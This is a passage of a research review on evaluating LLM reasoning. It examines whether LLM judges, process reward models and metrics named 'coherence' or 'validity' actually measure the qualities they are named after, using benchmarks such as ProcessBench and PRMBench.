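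Some judges pass a test of discriminant validity. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a judge built on Qwen-72B rated explanations of concepts for the quality of their analogies, their fluency and how well they followed instructions. Fifteen people rated analogy quality with the same rubric, and their ratings correlated about twice as strongly with the judge's analogy score as with either of its other scores. This was a fairly easy test, because the researchers had produced some explanations to contain analogies and others to be literal. People rated the analogy quality of the literal ones 1.32 on average, and that of the best group 3.80. Reasoning traces rarely differ so clearly on one dimension while staying similar on the others.

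### Halo effects and other causes

People's overall impressions can affect their ratings of separate dimensions, and the same may happen with LLM judges. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered study, tested 12 judges on student essays. It focused on *residual halo*, the correlation between traits that remained after a statistical model had accounted for differences between essays and raters, rather than on the raw correlations, which ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 for the judges. The judges' residual halo averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Among the trained human raters chosen for comparison, it ranged from almost none in one group (0.00 to 0.07) to 0.26 at the high end.

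The judges' average was higher than these raters' pooled figure of 0.15, but the two figures came from different essays and scoring schemes. When judges and people scored the same traits on the same essays, the people's figure was higher. The audit therefore doesn't establish that LLM judges are generally worse than trained people at keeping traits apart. It also found that judges differ considerably from one another, so a result for one model may not apply to another.

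A judge's general impression of a reasoning trace likely comes in part from whether the answer is right. A judge that calculates that Maya has 26 pens left and then sees 24 in the original pen trace might give the trace a 2 for coherence, even though it is coherent by Lee and Hockenmaier's definition. The coherence score would then reflect step validity.

Some prompts encourage judges to mix dimensions. One in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tells the judge to evaluate only one criterion, but also to "derive the correct answer" first and to give wrong answers low scores. These instructions make sense because the criterion is correctness. If someone changed only the criterion to coherence, correctness would become part of the coherence score.

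Hiding a trace's final answer from the judge may not help much. *Brittlebench* removed the final answer from each trace and told the judge to ignore whether the model had got the question right, but it also gave the judge the correct answer. A trace also often reveals its answer before the last line. For example, the pen trace without step 4 still contains the statement that 24 pens are left.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) finds that the mere presence of fluent reasoning sways weak judges, which then often accept wrong answers. Strong judges are more selective, but polished, misleading reasoning can still fool them. The paper argues that a model that struggles to tell whether an answer is correct is unlikely to judge the reasoning reliably. This is plausible, but being good at solving problems isn't enough, since DeepSeek wrote the best solutions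 in the statistics study and was still the worst judge.

A judge could agree with people on many texts by reacting to style, without measuring the quality its score is named after. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), predictors that read only the surface form of a text reproduced 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons between chatbot answers. The paper also tested seven judges with edits that should change a verdict and edits that should not. The judges scored 0.945 for staying stable under irrelevant edits but only 0.319 for responding to relevant ones. They were better at detecting that a claim had become broader than that it had become more certain.

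In other cases the definition itself combines the dimensions. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) uses a "reasoning quality" rubric that covers logical validity, coherence, relevance and completeness in a single score from 0 to 5. Under the rubric, the judge should not rely simply on whether the final answer is correct, but a 4 means "mostly correct and coherent reasoning". Even if the judge follows these instructions perfectly, readers can't tell from the score which of the four qualities is missing.

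### Do the proposed remedies work?

Nagarkar and colleagues asked for all three marks in one reply. A language model writes its reply in order, so it had already given the mark for correctness when it produced the mark for reasoning, and could easily repeat it. Separate calls remove this influence and are a reasonable precaution, but they can't be a complete solution. G-Eval has a separate prompt for each dimension, and Hu and colleagues also tested one criterion at a time, but in both cases the scores still did not separate the dimensions.

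Hu and colleagues told the models to rely only on the stated criterion, which brought slight and unstable improvements. They also had models list the relevant problems before rating, check their own ratings for outside influences, or read the definitions of other criteria. None of these had a consistently large effect. More detailed definitions made the scores for different dimensions somewhat less alike, but the models still reacted to damage that was irrelevant to the dimension they were rating.

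*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) finds that detailed prompts make ratings of conversations much more consistent, although no model was acceptably consistent on every criterion. But a judge could be consistent without telling the dimensions apart, for example by always giving coherence and relevance the same score.

A checklist that allows only one answer can also hide overlap. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) had a judge use a series of tests to give each reasoning failure one label. More than one category applied to 50.1% of the failures, so their labels depended on which test came first. Swapping the order of two tests changed the most common type of failure for 11 of the 12 models. Recording every category that applies would at least show the overlap.

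When a judge is given the whole trace, the later steps may lead it to rate an early step as more or less sensible than it was. Do and colleagues therefore developed *causal stepwise evaluation* (CaSE), in which the judge rates one step at a time on a single dimension and receives only the question and the preceding steps. For step 3 of the pen trace, it would receive the question and steps 1 and 2, but not the final answer in step 4.

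They compared CaSE with judging from the whole trace, using seven models as judges and labels from their mathematics education experts. The table shows macro-F1 averaged over the seven judges. Macro-F1 gives good and bad steps equal weight, so a judge that passed every step would score just under 0.5.

| Dimension | Grade-school problems, whole trace | Grade-school problems, CaSE | Competition problems, whole trace | Competition problems, CaSE |
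|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Coherence | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Correctness | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

CaSE improves judgments of correctness most, and much of the gain in coherence comes from the weakest judge, Phi-3.5-mini. Its coherence score rose from 0.50 to 0.61 on the grade-school problems, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.76 to 0.77 and hardly changed on the competition problems. If hindsight were the main problem, one might expect CaSE to improve relevance and coherence more than correctness. Some of the improvement may instead come from giving the judge a single step to evaluate.

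Larger judges generally agree more with the experts. With CaSE, macro-F1 for coherence on grade-school problems ranges from 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3 to 0.77 for GPT-4o. But Do and colleagues compare each score only with the label of the same name. Relevance and coherence often occur together in their data, so a judge could score fairly well on both without distinguishing them. Their results therefore don't show whether stronger judges separate the dimensions better.

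CaSE has also had mixed results outside mathematics. *Beyond Output Correctness* applied it to reasoning about code, mostly with GPT-4 as the judge, and compared the scores with expert labels for whether the reasoning was correct. Somers' D was between −0.02 and 0.04 on three datasets and 0.35 on the fourth, which involved finding bugs. The highest value for a plain LLM judge was 0.09.

These near-zero results are evidence against using CaSE as a general test of sound reasoning. Part of the problem is that CaSE averages the steps, so if a judge fails one step out of ten, the trace still scores 0.9, even when that step ruins the argument. The results don't necessarily show that "relevance" and "coherence" are the wrong names, since a score for either need not track correctness.

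If correctness affects every rating, researchers can control for it by comparing traces that are equally accurate. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), which evaluates reasoning about chess, reports such comparisons. Three judges, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, rate each of four dimensions separately. Comparing equally accurate traces should reduce the influence of correctness, but it can't separate dimensions whose definitions overlap. The study's definition of fluency, for example, includes "coherent transitions between ideas", so even a perfect judge would give a lower fluency score for some kinds of incoherence.

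### A commercial "reasoning coherence" score

Companies also sell scores whose names are justified mainly by the wording of a prompt. Galileo, which makes software for evaluating AI applications, offers a Reasoning Coherence score for AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks). An LLM judge rates an agent's reasoning as coherent (1) or not (0), and the software can combine several of these ratings. Splunk, another software company, documents an evaluator with the same name and an almost identical rubric.

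The rubric begins with logical consistency. Contradictions, circular arguments and conclusions that don't follow count as incoherent, so the pen trace with the wrong subtraction would probably fail. But an agent can also fail for departing from the user's instructions, searching the web for common knowledge, or using a web search when a more specialized tool is available. An agent could reason without contradiction and still get a 0 because it searched the web for the number of inches in a foot.

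Galileo reports testing GPT-4.1 as a judge against expert labels on an internal dataset of agent conversations. The F1 score for coherent cases was 0.88. The judge recognized 96.5% of the coherent cases but also labeled 21% of the incoherent ones as coherent. The reported precision and recall imply that about half the test cases were incoherent. If only 5% of cases in everyday use were incoherent and the error rates stayed the same, nearly half of the traces the judge flagged as incoherent would be false alarms.

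This is more validation than many published metrics have, and it is evidence that the judge can apply the rubric. But Galileo doesn't report the size of the dataset, how well the experts agreed, or how the score relates to ratings of correctness, relevance or instruction-following. A developer who sees a 0 has to read the judge's explanation to learn whether the agent contradicted itself or just made an unnecessary search.

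## Do process reward models score sound steps or likely success?

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a reasoning trace. Its training labels determine what the score measures, as the prompt does for an LLM judge. Some labels record whether a step is right, and others record how often a model reaches the right answer from that step. Developers use the name PRM for models trained on either kind of label.

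### Two ways to label a step

People can read each step and mark it right or wrong, as they did for PRM800K. These labels are meant to measure step validity. To avoid paying human readers, many developers use *Monte Carlo estimation* instead. They cut a trace off after a step, have a language model finish the solution several times, and check the final answers. The share of correct answers becomes the step's score, which is meant to measure utility.

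The pen trace shows how much the two labels can differ. Suppose a model receives the trace through step 3, "Taking 10 pens from 36 pens leaves 24 pens", and writes ten continuations. Seven correct the error and answer 26, and three answer 24. The step's *soft label* is 7/10, or 0.7. Many developers use a *hard label*, which is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise, so this step gets a 1. A person would mark the step wrong. The 0.7 is a good estimate of the model's chance of success, but it doesn't measure whether the subtraction is correct.

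Sound steps can also get bad labels. If a problem is so hard that only 5% of continuations from a sound step succeed, there is a 66% chance that all eight continuations will fail and the step will get a hard label of 0. On an easier problem, a wrong step from which the model recovers only 10% of the time still has a 57% chance of getting a hard label of 1.

The label also depends on the model that writes the continuations. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that hard labels from seven such models agreed with PRM800K's human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) found that two models led to the same hard label for 79% of steps, and for fewer in long solutions. This variation is acceptable in a utility score, because a step may be more useful to one model than to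 another. It is a problem in a soundness score, because whether a step such as 36 − 10 = 24 is correct doesn't depend on which model continues the solution.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a process reward model (PRM), which evaluates whether the current step is correct, from a *value model*, which estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. But two papers from May 2026 define PRM scores in incompatible ways. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines them as step correctness, while *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines them as the probability that the final answer will be correct. *PRISM* (2026) combines a model's judgments of the steps with its judgment of the final answer, and caps the "PRM score" below 0.3 if the model judges the answer wrong.

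### ProcessBench and right answers from wrong steps

ProcessBench, a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, tests whether a model can identify the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote its 3,400 solutions to problems from four datasets, which range from grade-school to olympiad level. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the tested model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a model that marks every solution as sound scores 0.

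Zheng and colleagues sampled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Among those with right answers, the share with flawed reasoning was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% (259 of 500) on Omni-MATH. The 259 solutions came from 2024 models, and not all of them contain a false statement, because the annotators also counted a missing justification as an error if it affected the solution's validity. Still, the share rose with problem difficulty for every model.

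Monte Carlo labeling treats a correct answer as evidence that the steps before it are sound. That inference is nearly always right on grade-school problems but may be wrong about half the time on olympiad problems, which is a serious flaw when the labels are used in place of human ones.

The early results fit this explanation. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd, a large dataset with Monte Carlo labels, had an average F1 of 31.5 on ProcessBench. One that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human labels reached 56.5. The general reasoning model o1-mini reached 87.9 when prompted to find the error, which suggests that in 2024 a good general model prompted as a judge found errors better than any of these specialized models.

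### The same solutions with different labels

Zhang and colleagues, from the same company as the ProcessBench team, made a closer comparison by training PRMs from one base model on different kinds of labels. They tested each PRM on ProcessBench and on *best-of-8*, in which the PRM picks one of eight solutions to a problem and gets credit if the final answer is right. The table gives averages over seven datasets for best-of-8 and four for ProcessBench.

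| Training labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, new data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| LLM judge, same new data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The PRMs in the last three rows rank in opposite orders on the two tests. The one trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, with the least training data. The best-of-8 differences are small, though, and none of these PRMs beat a majority vote among the eight answers (66.2). The safest conclusion is that best-of-8 scores barely distinguish PRMs that differ greatly at finding errors.

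The middle two rows are the cleanest comparison because only the labels differ. On GSM8K, the PRM with Monte Carlo labels had a higher F1 than the one with the judge's labels (74.0 against 60.9), but on Omni-MATH its F1 was much lower (19.8 against 36.1). It approved only 54% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 95% for the PRM with the judge's labels. One would expect this from a score for likely success, since even a sound step has a low chance of success on a very hard problem. But the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd failed in the opposite way, approving 95% of the sound solutions and finding the error in just 4% of the flawed ones.

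ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step are the most revealing cases, because a measure of sound steps should score the wrong step low, while a measure of likely success could still score it high. On the 259 such solutions from Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels found the error 1.2% of the time, and the PRM trained on human labels found it 28.2% of the time. Best-of-8 gives full credit for choosing one of these solutions, so a PRM that correctly rejects them can lose points.

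How to combine step scores depends on what they mean. Suppose each of three steps gets 0.8. If 0.8 is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier ones are, the probability that all three are right is 0.8³, or 0.51. If 0.8 is the chance of reaching the right answer from that point, it already covers the rest of the solution, so multiplying makes no sense and the last score is the best estimate. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in best-of-8 selection, where the last score worked better than the product or the minimum with Monte Carlo labels, but worse with human or judge labels.

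The same study found that four public PRMs, including the one from Math-Shepherd, gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so these models seem to have been scoring answers to a considerable extent.

### Can one score do both jobs?

A PRM can be good at both finding errors and predicting success. Zhang and colleagues kept only the training solutions for which the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on where the error was. The PRM they released, trained on data filtered this way, scored 67.6 on best-of-8 and 73.5 on ProcessBench, better than every other PRM in the table on both tests. Plotting their results for many PRMs, Lee and Hockenmaier found that scores on one test explained 69% of the variance in scores on the other.

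Xie and colleagues changed the Monte Carlo procedure. If a continuation reached the right answer by explicitly correcting the step being labeled, they counted it as a failure. In the pen example, all seven successes would become failures, and the label would fall from 0.7 to 0. Average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 to 44.3, and best-of-8 accuracy rose from 71.5 to 74.7.

In one of their examples, the problem is to find the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. A PRM trained on ordinary Monte Carlo labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100, and the one trained on the corrected labels gave it 42.6.

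Another approach measures how a step *changes* the chance of success. If the chance is 0.98 before the wrong subtraction and 0.7 after it, the drop points to the error. A sound step on a hard problem might leave the chance at 0.05, which is low but no lower than before. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) classifies ProcessBench steps by such differences between successive scores. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), PAV, a reward based on progress toward the answer, led to an average F1 of 36.6, compared with 27.7 for plain Monte Carlo labels. The approach helps, but it can't catch a mistake that the continuing model always repairs, because the chance never drops.

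Labels for individual steps still seem to be worth collecting. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) reports that the best ProcessBench result in its comparison came from a PRM trained on large-scale step labels, and that a PRM trained on pseudo-labels had a very low F1.

### What PRMBench can separate

ProcessBench shows whether a PRM finds errors, but not which types. PRMBench, by Song and colleagues, has separate test cases for each of nine error types. GPT-4o made the cases by rewriting sound solutions from PRM800K to insert a particular type of error. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and accepted over 92% of the changes as correct. The table shows average scores, which combine performance on sound and wrong steps. Random guessing scores 50.

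| Test cases | 14 PRMs | 4 proprietary models as judges | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary step | 50.5 | 64.6 | 80.2 |
| Circular reasoning | 52.9 | 62.0 | 81.7 |
| Factual mistake | 61.5 | 72.4 | 84.8 |
| Contradiction between steps | 58.1 | 68.6 | 85.0 |
| Rule applied where it does not hold | 56.3 | 70.4 | 81.3 |
| Confident false statement | 64.2 | 70.7 | 86.1 |
| Missing premise | 54.4 | 61.6 | 81.6 |
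| Subtly altered statement | 59.5 | 65.6 | 82.1 |
| Different correct solution | 95.3 | 99.3 | 96.2 |

The PRMs do worst on unnecessary steps. Such steps can be perfectly valid, and they shouldn't much change the chance of a right answer, so a PRM could measure either validity or likely success well and still score about 50 here. Song and colleagues nonetheless treat the low scores as a weakness. The high scores in the last row mean little, because a model can do well on these error-free cases by approving every step.

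Models that detect contradictions well also tend to detect missing premises well. Lee and Hockenmaier use these two classes to represent step validity and coherence in their sense. In Song and colleagues' table, scores on the two classes correlate at 0.92 across the 14 PRMs and at 0.73 across all 25 models tested. Lee and Hockenmaier conclude that the ability to evaluate one dimension very likely transfers to the other, but add that a high correlation doesn't make the criteria duplicates.

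The correlation is across evaluators, not traces. Better PRMs may detect both kinds of error even if the errors rarely occur in the same trace. Similarly, doctors who are good at spotting broken bones may also be good at spotting pneumonia, because they had better training or take more care, but that doesn't mean patients with broken bones tend to have pneumonia.

The correlation of 0.92 could reflect a shared ability, but the benchmark could also produce a high correlation. The same model inserted both kinds of error into the same kind of solution. PRMs also differ in how readily they label steps as correct. ReasonEval-7B, for example, correctly classified 95.5% of the sound steps but only 21.2% of the wrong ones. A tendency to accept steps lowers a PRM's scores on every type of error, regardless of its ability to assess premises or detect contradictions.

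Other correlations in the table support this more general reading. Across the 14 PRMs, detecting missing premises correlates at 0.96 with detecting factual mistakes, which is higher than its correlation with detecting contradictions. Detecting missing premises and detecting contradictions each correlate at only 0.5 to 0.6 with detecting unnecessary steps. So PRMBench partly separates redundancy from the other dimensions, but among these PRMs it can't separate coherence from step validity.

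Other models can also be much better at one of these tasks than the other. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, prompted as a judge, scored 71.6 on contradictions, close to the best result, but 47.4 on missing premises, slightly worse than guessing. That gap is hard to explain if detecting contradictions and detecting missing premises are the same skill.

To find out whether a particular PRM separates the dimensions, a researcher would have to compare its scores on traces whose only flaw is a contradiction with its scores on traces whose only flaw is a missing premise. Most PRMs give each step a single score. If that score falls in both cases, it may be good for detecting errors, but researchers can't use it to tell which dimension the step fails on.

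Song and colleagues also compared PRMBench scores with best-of-8 accuracy for seven PRMs, and found a Somers' D of −0.05. Math-Shepherd's PRM had the lowest PRMBench score of the seven and the second-highest best-of-8 accuracy. But the seven accuracies ranged only from 72.7% to 75.1%, so small chance differences could reorder them. The result therefore may not conflict with the strong relationship that Lee and Hockenmaier found between ProcessBench and best-of-8.

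### When likely success is the right thing to measure

A defender of Monte Carlo labels can reply that search doesn't require knowing whether every step is sound. Suppose a program has two unfinished solutions. One contains an error that the model will almost certainly correct, and has a 90% chance of ending correctly. The other has no errors so far but leads into a long calculation, and has a 30% chance. The program is more likely to reach the right answer if it continues the first. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* defines its score for this use, since a search has to evaluate partial solutions before their outcomes are known.

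The reply is convincing for search and partly convincing for training. *StepWiser* (2025) trains a judge on step labels grounded in verified final answers. A major advantage of such methods, according to the paper, is that the judge is easy to train while the reasoning model is changing. Human labels would soon be out of date. But a utility score isn't automatically a good reward. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), accuracy on a mathematics test collapsed early in training whether the reward came from an ordinary PRM or from one that ranks steps by expected success.

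The name matters when someone uses the score to describe the reasoning. A tutoring program that relied on Monte Carlo scores might tell a student that the wrong subtraction is fine because a strong model would recover from it. The scores could also mislead anyone who wants to locate a model's mistakes, or to check its working when the answer is known to be right. A score derived from answers has the same weakness that Nwadike and colleagues see in answer accuracy.

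*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) separates soundness from likely success within one model. The model first predicts whether a step contains an error, then uses that prediction to estimate how much the step helps to reach a solution. A user could then use either estimate.

### What score should a corrected error get?

Current reasoning models often write long traces in which they check and revise earlier steps. After step 3, the pen trace could instead continue with "Wait, 36 minus 10 is 26. So Maya has 26 pens left." This corrects the earlier subtraction error and reaches the right answer. Recent definitions differ considerably in how they label such a trace.

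| Source | Wrong subtraction | Correction | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Wrong | Right | Right |
| *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) | Trace so far contains an error | Still contains an error | Still contains an error |
| *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* | Chance of success, perhaps 0.7 | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |
| Zheng and colleagues | First error | No label | No label |

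Under the definition in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, from June 2026, an error is permanent, so no later correction can improve the label. This avoids arguments about whether a step that builds on a wrong one is "right". Yang and colleagues instead label a step wrong if it builds on an earlier error (*error propagation*) and right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach (*error cessation*).

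Most older PRMs were not trained on such recoveries, because developers discarded everything after the first error. Yang and colleagues tested three of them on solutions with correct final answers, some free of errors and others containing mistakes that the model had later corrected. The figures show how often each PRM classified a solution as correct.

| PRM | No errors | Corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
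| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Math-Shepherd | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 |

Yang and colleagues interpret the drop as a loss of effectiveness. But these solutions contain wrong steps, so a PRM that measures step validity should give some of their steps low scores. Whether 0.27 is a bad result depends on whether the PRM is meant to judge every step or the solution's outcome. The result for Math-Shepherd is odd under either interpretation, since its labels are supposed to reflect likely success and all these solutions succeeded.

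*The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) studied backtracking in 6,000 traces that the model Qwen3-8B wrote for AIME competition problems. A single early repair was often compatible with correct reasoning. Incorrect traces more often had serious backtracking that persisted and clustered late. A rule that gives every correction the same credit or penalty would miss this difference.

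*First Try Matters* (2025) found that the reflections reasoning models write after reaching a first candidate answer rarely change that answer. A model can also "correct" a step that was right. In *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a judge labels the steps of traces with verified answers, and one of its five labels, *reversion*, is for needless second-guessing of correct reasoning. If a model changed Maya's 26 pens to 24 and then back to 26, a Monte Carlo score might hardly reflect the error, while a person would find a sound step, a wrong one and a repair.

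## How does a wrongly named metric distort conclusions?

A wrongly named score does little harm while people use it only for what they have tested. Someone who calls a Monte Carlo score "step correctness" but uses it only to guide a search will still get a good search. The wrong name becomes harmful when a conclusion depends on it. Recent papers contain such conclusions about how qualities of reasoning relate to each other, what makes good training data, whether traces are faithful, and which model is best.

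### RQEval: is coherence unrelated to correctness?

Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, score models on six dimensions with a program called RQEval. Five of these are correctness, consistency (giving the same answer when asked three times), robustness to rewording, efficiency, and stability (writing similar traces each time). The sixth is "local logical coherence". An NLI model compares each sentence of a trace with the next, and

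local logical coherence = 1 − share of neighboring pairs labeled as contradictions.

The score averages over pairs, so it avoids most of the length effect in ROSCOE's Self-Consistency. But a one-sentence response automatically gets a 1, and the original pen trace probably would too.

Şenol and colleagues tested seven models on four datasets, which gives 28 data points. In the first version of their paper, coherence and correctness correlated at −0.17, and they called the two "orthogonal". In the current version, the correlation is −0.08, and coherence has no statistically significant correlation with any of the other five scores. They treat this as their clearest evidence of discriminant validity.

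Random numbers would pass the same test. With 28 independent points, the correlation between a random score and anything else usually falls between −0.37 and 0.37. RQEval's coherence score has correlations of −0.26 to 0.00 with the other five scores, which are within that range. A very noisy measure of coherence would also have low correlations, because noise weakens them. If coherence and correctness truly correlated at 0.5 but the coherence score had a reliability of 0.1, the expected correlation would be at most 0.16. Low correlations with other dimensions support a score only if it also agrees with an independent measure of its own dimension. The correlation table includes no human ratings of coherence, and the paper cites earlier work in which NLI-based scores correlated with human judgments at no more than 0.453.

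The data also can't establish that the correlation is zero. If the 28 points were independent, a correlation of −0.17 would have a 95% confidence interval of −0.51 to 0.21, and the current −0.08 would have one of −0.44 to 0.29. Both intervals include a moderate negative relationship and a weak positive one. The researchers acknowledge that the points are not fully independent, because each of the seven models appears four times, so the uncertainty could well be larger.

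Pooling the datasets hides a further problem. The first version's figures allow a separate calculation for each dataset, with seven models in each:

| Dataset | Average coherence score | Correlation between coherence and correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 0.78 | −0.62 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 0.89 | −0.91 |
| Synthetic questions | 0.90 | 0.43 |

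On StrategyQA, the more accurate of the seven models had clearly lower coherence scores, so coherence and accuracy were far from orthogonal. One guess is that some weak models got full marks for coherence because they answered in a single sentence. The other three correlations could be due to chance. Differences between datasets account for about 64% of the variation in the coherence score, and differences between models for only about 13%, so the score may depend more on the kind of text given to the NLI model than on how well a model reasons.

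In the first version, 11 of the 15 pairs of scores had absolute correlations below 0.5, which the researchers took as confirmation that the dimensions were largely separate. In the current version, only 6 pairs do, and 5 of those involve the coherence score. Among the other five dimensions, only one of the ten pairs is below 0.5.

Much of the change came from a mismatch between the metric's name and its calculation. The paper defined "consistency" as giving the same final answer, but the original program compared the full text of the responses, so two responses that gave the same answer in different words counted as inconsistent. When the program was corrected to compare only the final answers, the correlation between consistency and correctness rose from 0.16 to 0.93. Consistency had appeared independent of correctness because the program was measuring whether the wording matched. The researchers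 found and corrected the error themselves, and they now advise readers not to treat the six dimensions as equally informative.

They also acknowledge in the limitations section that the coherence score detects local contradictions and does not assess whether the whole argument is valid. Their result is reasonable if it means that, in this sample, a model's accuracy was a poor guide to how often an NLI model flagged contradictions between its neighboring sentences. It gives much less support to their suggestion that correct answers can arise from incoherent reasoning. The suggestion is probably true, but each of the 28 points is an average over more than 200 questions, so the points can't show whether the traces with correct answers were the ones with contradictions.

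### Smoothness and the choice of training data

Developers often train a model on another model's reasoning traces, and would like to know which traces will work before they pay for the training. Langner, Pihulski and colleagues (2026), in *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?*, looked for scores that predict how well traces will work. They compared four versions of the traces for about 22,500 problems in Polish, keeping the questions and answers the same. "Detailed" was the original, "Summarized" was much shorter, "Lengthy" was padded out, and "BabyThink" used childlike language with vague filler in place of some calculations. They then trained two Polish models on each version, PLLuM with 8 billion parameters and Bielik with 11 billion.

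One of their scores, "Semantic Flow", is the average cosine similarity between consecutive sentences, much like the coherence score from the start of this report. They interpret it as measuring "narrative smoothness, and transitional logic". They also had an LLM judge rate each step on Lee and Hockenmaier's four criteria.

| Version | Length in tokens | Semantic Flow | Judge's coherence | Judge's validity | Smaller model, average accuracy | Larger model, mathematics |
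|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarized | 399 | 0.881 | 96.7 | 87.3 | 46.3% | 27.6% |
| Detailed | 2,613 | 0.868 | 97.5 | 94.3 | 51.3% | 57.7% |
| BabyThink | 3,729 | 0.861 | 91.4 | 65.8 | 40.5% | 28.5% |
| Lengthy | 9,930 | 0.856 | 98.5 | 95.2 | 34.9% | 66.7% |

Semantic Alignment (the similarity between trace and question) and Semantic Flow best predicted the smaller model's improvement, with average rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.65. For the larger model on mathematics and code, the best predictor was a "redundancy ratio" (1.0), followed by the judge's validity and coherence scores (0.80 each), while Semantic Flow had a correlation of −0.80. Langner and colleagues conclude that narrative smoothness often interferes with strict logical derivation.

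Trace length may be a simpler explanation for the results in the table. Semantic Flow falls exactly as length rises across these four versions, so every rank correlation with Semantic Flow is also a correlation with length, with the sign reversed. The same numbers can be described as "smooth traces hurt the larger model at mathematics" or "longer traces helped it." A developer who believed the first description might rewrite traces to make the transitions rougher, which would achieve nothing if length was what mattered.

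Semantic Flow is also negatively correlated with the judge's coherence ratings. The rank correlation across the four versions is −0.4, and the version with the lowest Semantic Flow has the highest coherence. At least one of the two measures can't be measuring how well the steps connect. Four versions are a very small sample, but a score that tracked transitional logic should correlate better with the coherence ratings.

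The judge's ratings also have a naming problem. Under Lee and Hockenmaier's definitions, leaving out a step makes the next step incoherent, but the next step is still valid if it follows from the question and the earlier steps. Summarizing a trace should therefore lower its coherence score. The Summarized version scored only 0.8 points lower than the original on coherence, but 7 points lower on validity. Langner and colleagues explain that the judge treated the omitted steps as logical gaps and penalized them under validity. A reader using Lee and Hockenmaier's definition of validity would conclude that summarizing had introduced false inferences. The judge's validity and coherence scores also rank the four versions in the same order, so their correlations with model performance are identical, and the study can't show which of the two matters.

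Each rank correlation compares only four versions, so none can be statistically significant by the usual two-sided test. Four items can be ordered in 24 ways, and unrelated numbers would produce a perfect correlation, positive or negative, about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The paper describes its correlations as strong and significant, but only 11 of the 162 it reports for individual benchmarks and subjects are perfect, and chance alone would produce about 13. Small changes in the scores could also remove the perfect correlations for the redundancy ratio (the share by which a compression program shrinks the text), because three of the four versions score between 0.622 and 0.629.

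If a score that takes little compute picks the better training set, a developer can in principle use it without knowing why it works, whatever it is called. But to predict what will happen with a fifth dataset, the developer needs to know whether smoothness or length was responsible for the earlier results, since a new dataset could easily be both long and smooth. The experiment's design is good, because only the traces differ. Its most useful result, which doesn't depend on any of these scores, is that the padded traces raised the larger model's accuracy on mathematics from 59.3% to 66.7% and lowered the smaller model's average accuracy from 49.4% to 34.9%.

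### Keeping coherence apart from validity

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, are more careful about what their score allows them to claim. They studied what happens to a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward depended only on the final answer. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and problems from GSM8K.

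One paper on reinforcement learning calls a reasoning trace "coherent" if GPT-4o finds no error in it, and reserves "valid" for a trace whose whole argument is logically sound, which couldn't be checked at scale. The paper treats coherence as necessary for validity but not sufficient. Coherence improved with training, and the paper warns against reading this as better logic. If the score had been called "validity", the same result would have read as a claim that reinforcement learning teaches sound reasoning.

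The distinction is valuable, but their definition of coherence is unusual. GPT-4o checked for false premises, wrong rules, missing steps and arithmetic mistakes. These errors cover groundedness and much of step validity, as well as coherence as Lee and Hockenmaier define it. The original pen trace would count as incoherent under the broader definition because its subtraction is wrong.

The definition of coherence also guarantees one of the results, because a trace can be coherent only if its final answer is correct. On problems that only the trained model solved, its coherence was about 85%, while the original model's was necessarily 0%. The fairer comparison is on problems both models solved, where the trained model still did better and reached up to 96%. The abstract also says that training improves coherence "without necessarily producing valid or correct solutions". The data can't show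 this for incorrect solutions, because the definition excludes them.

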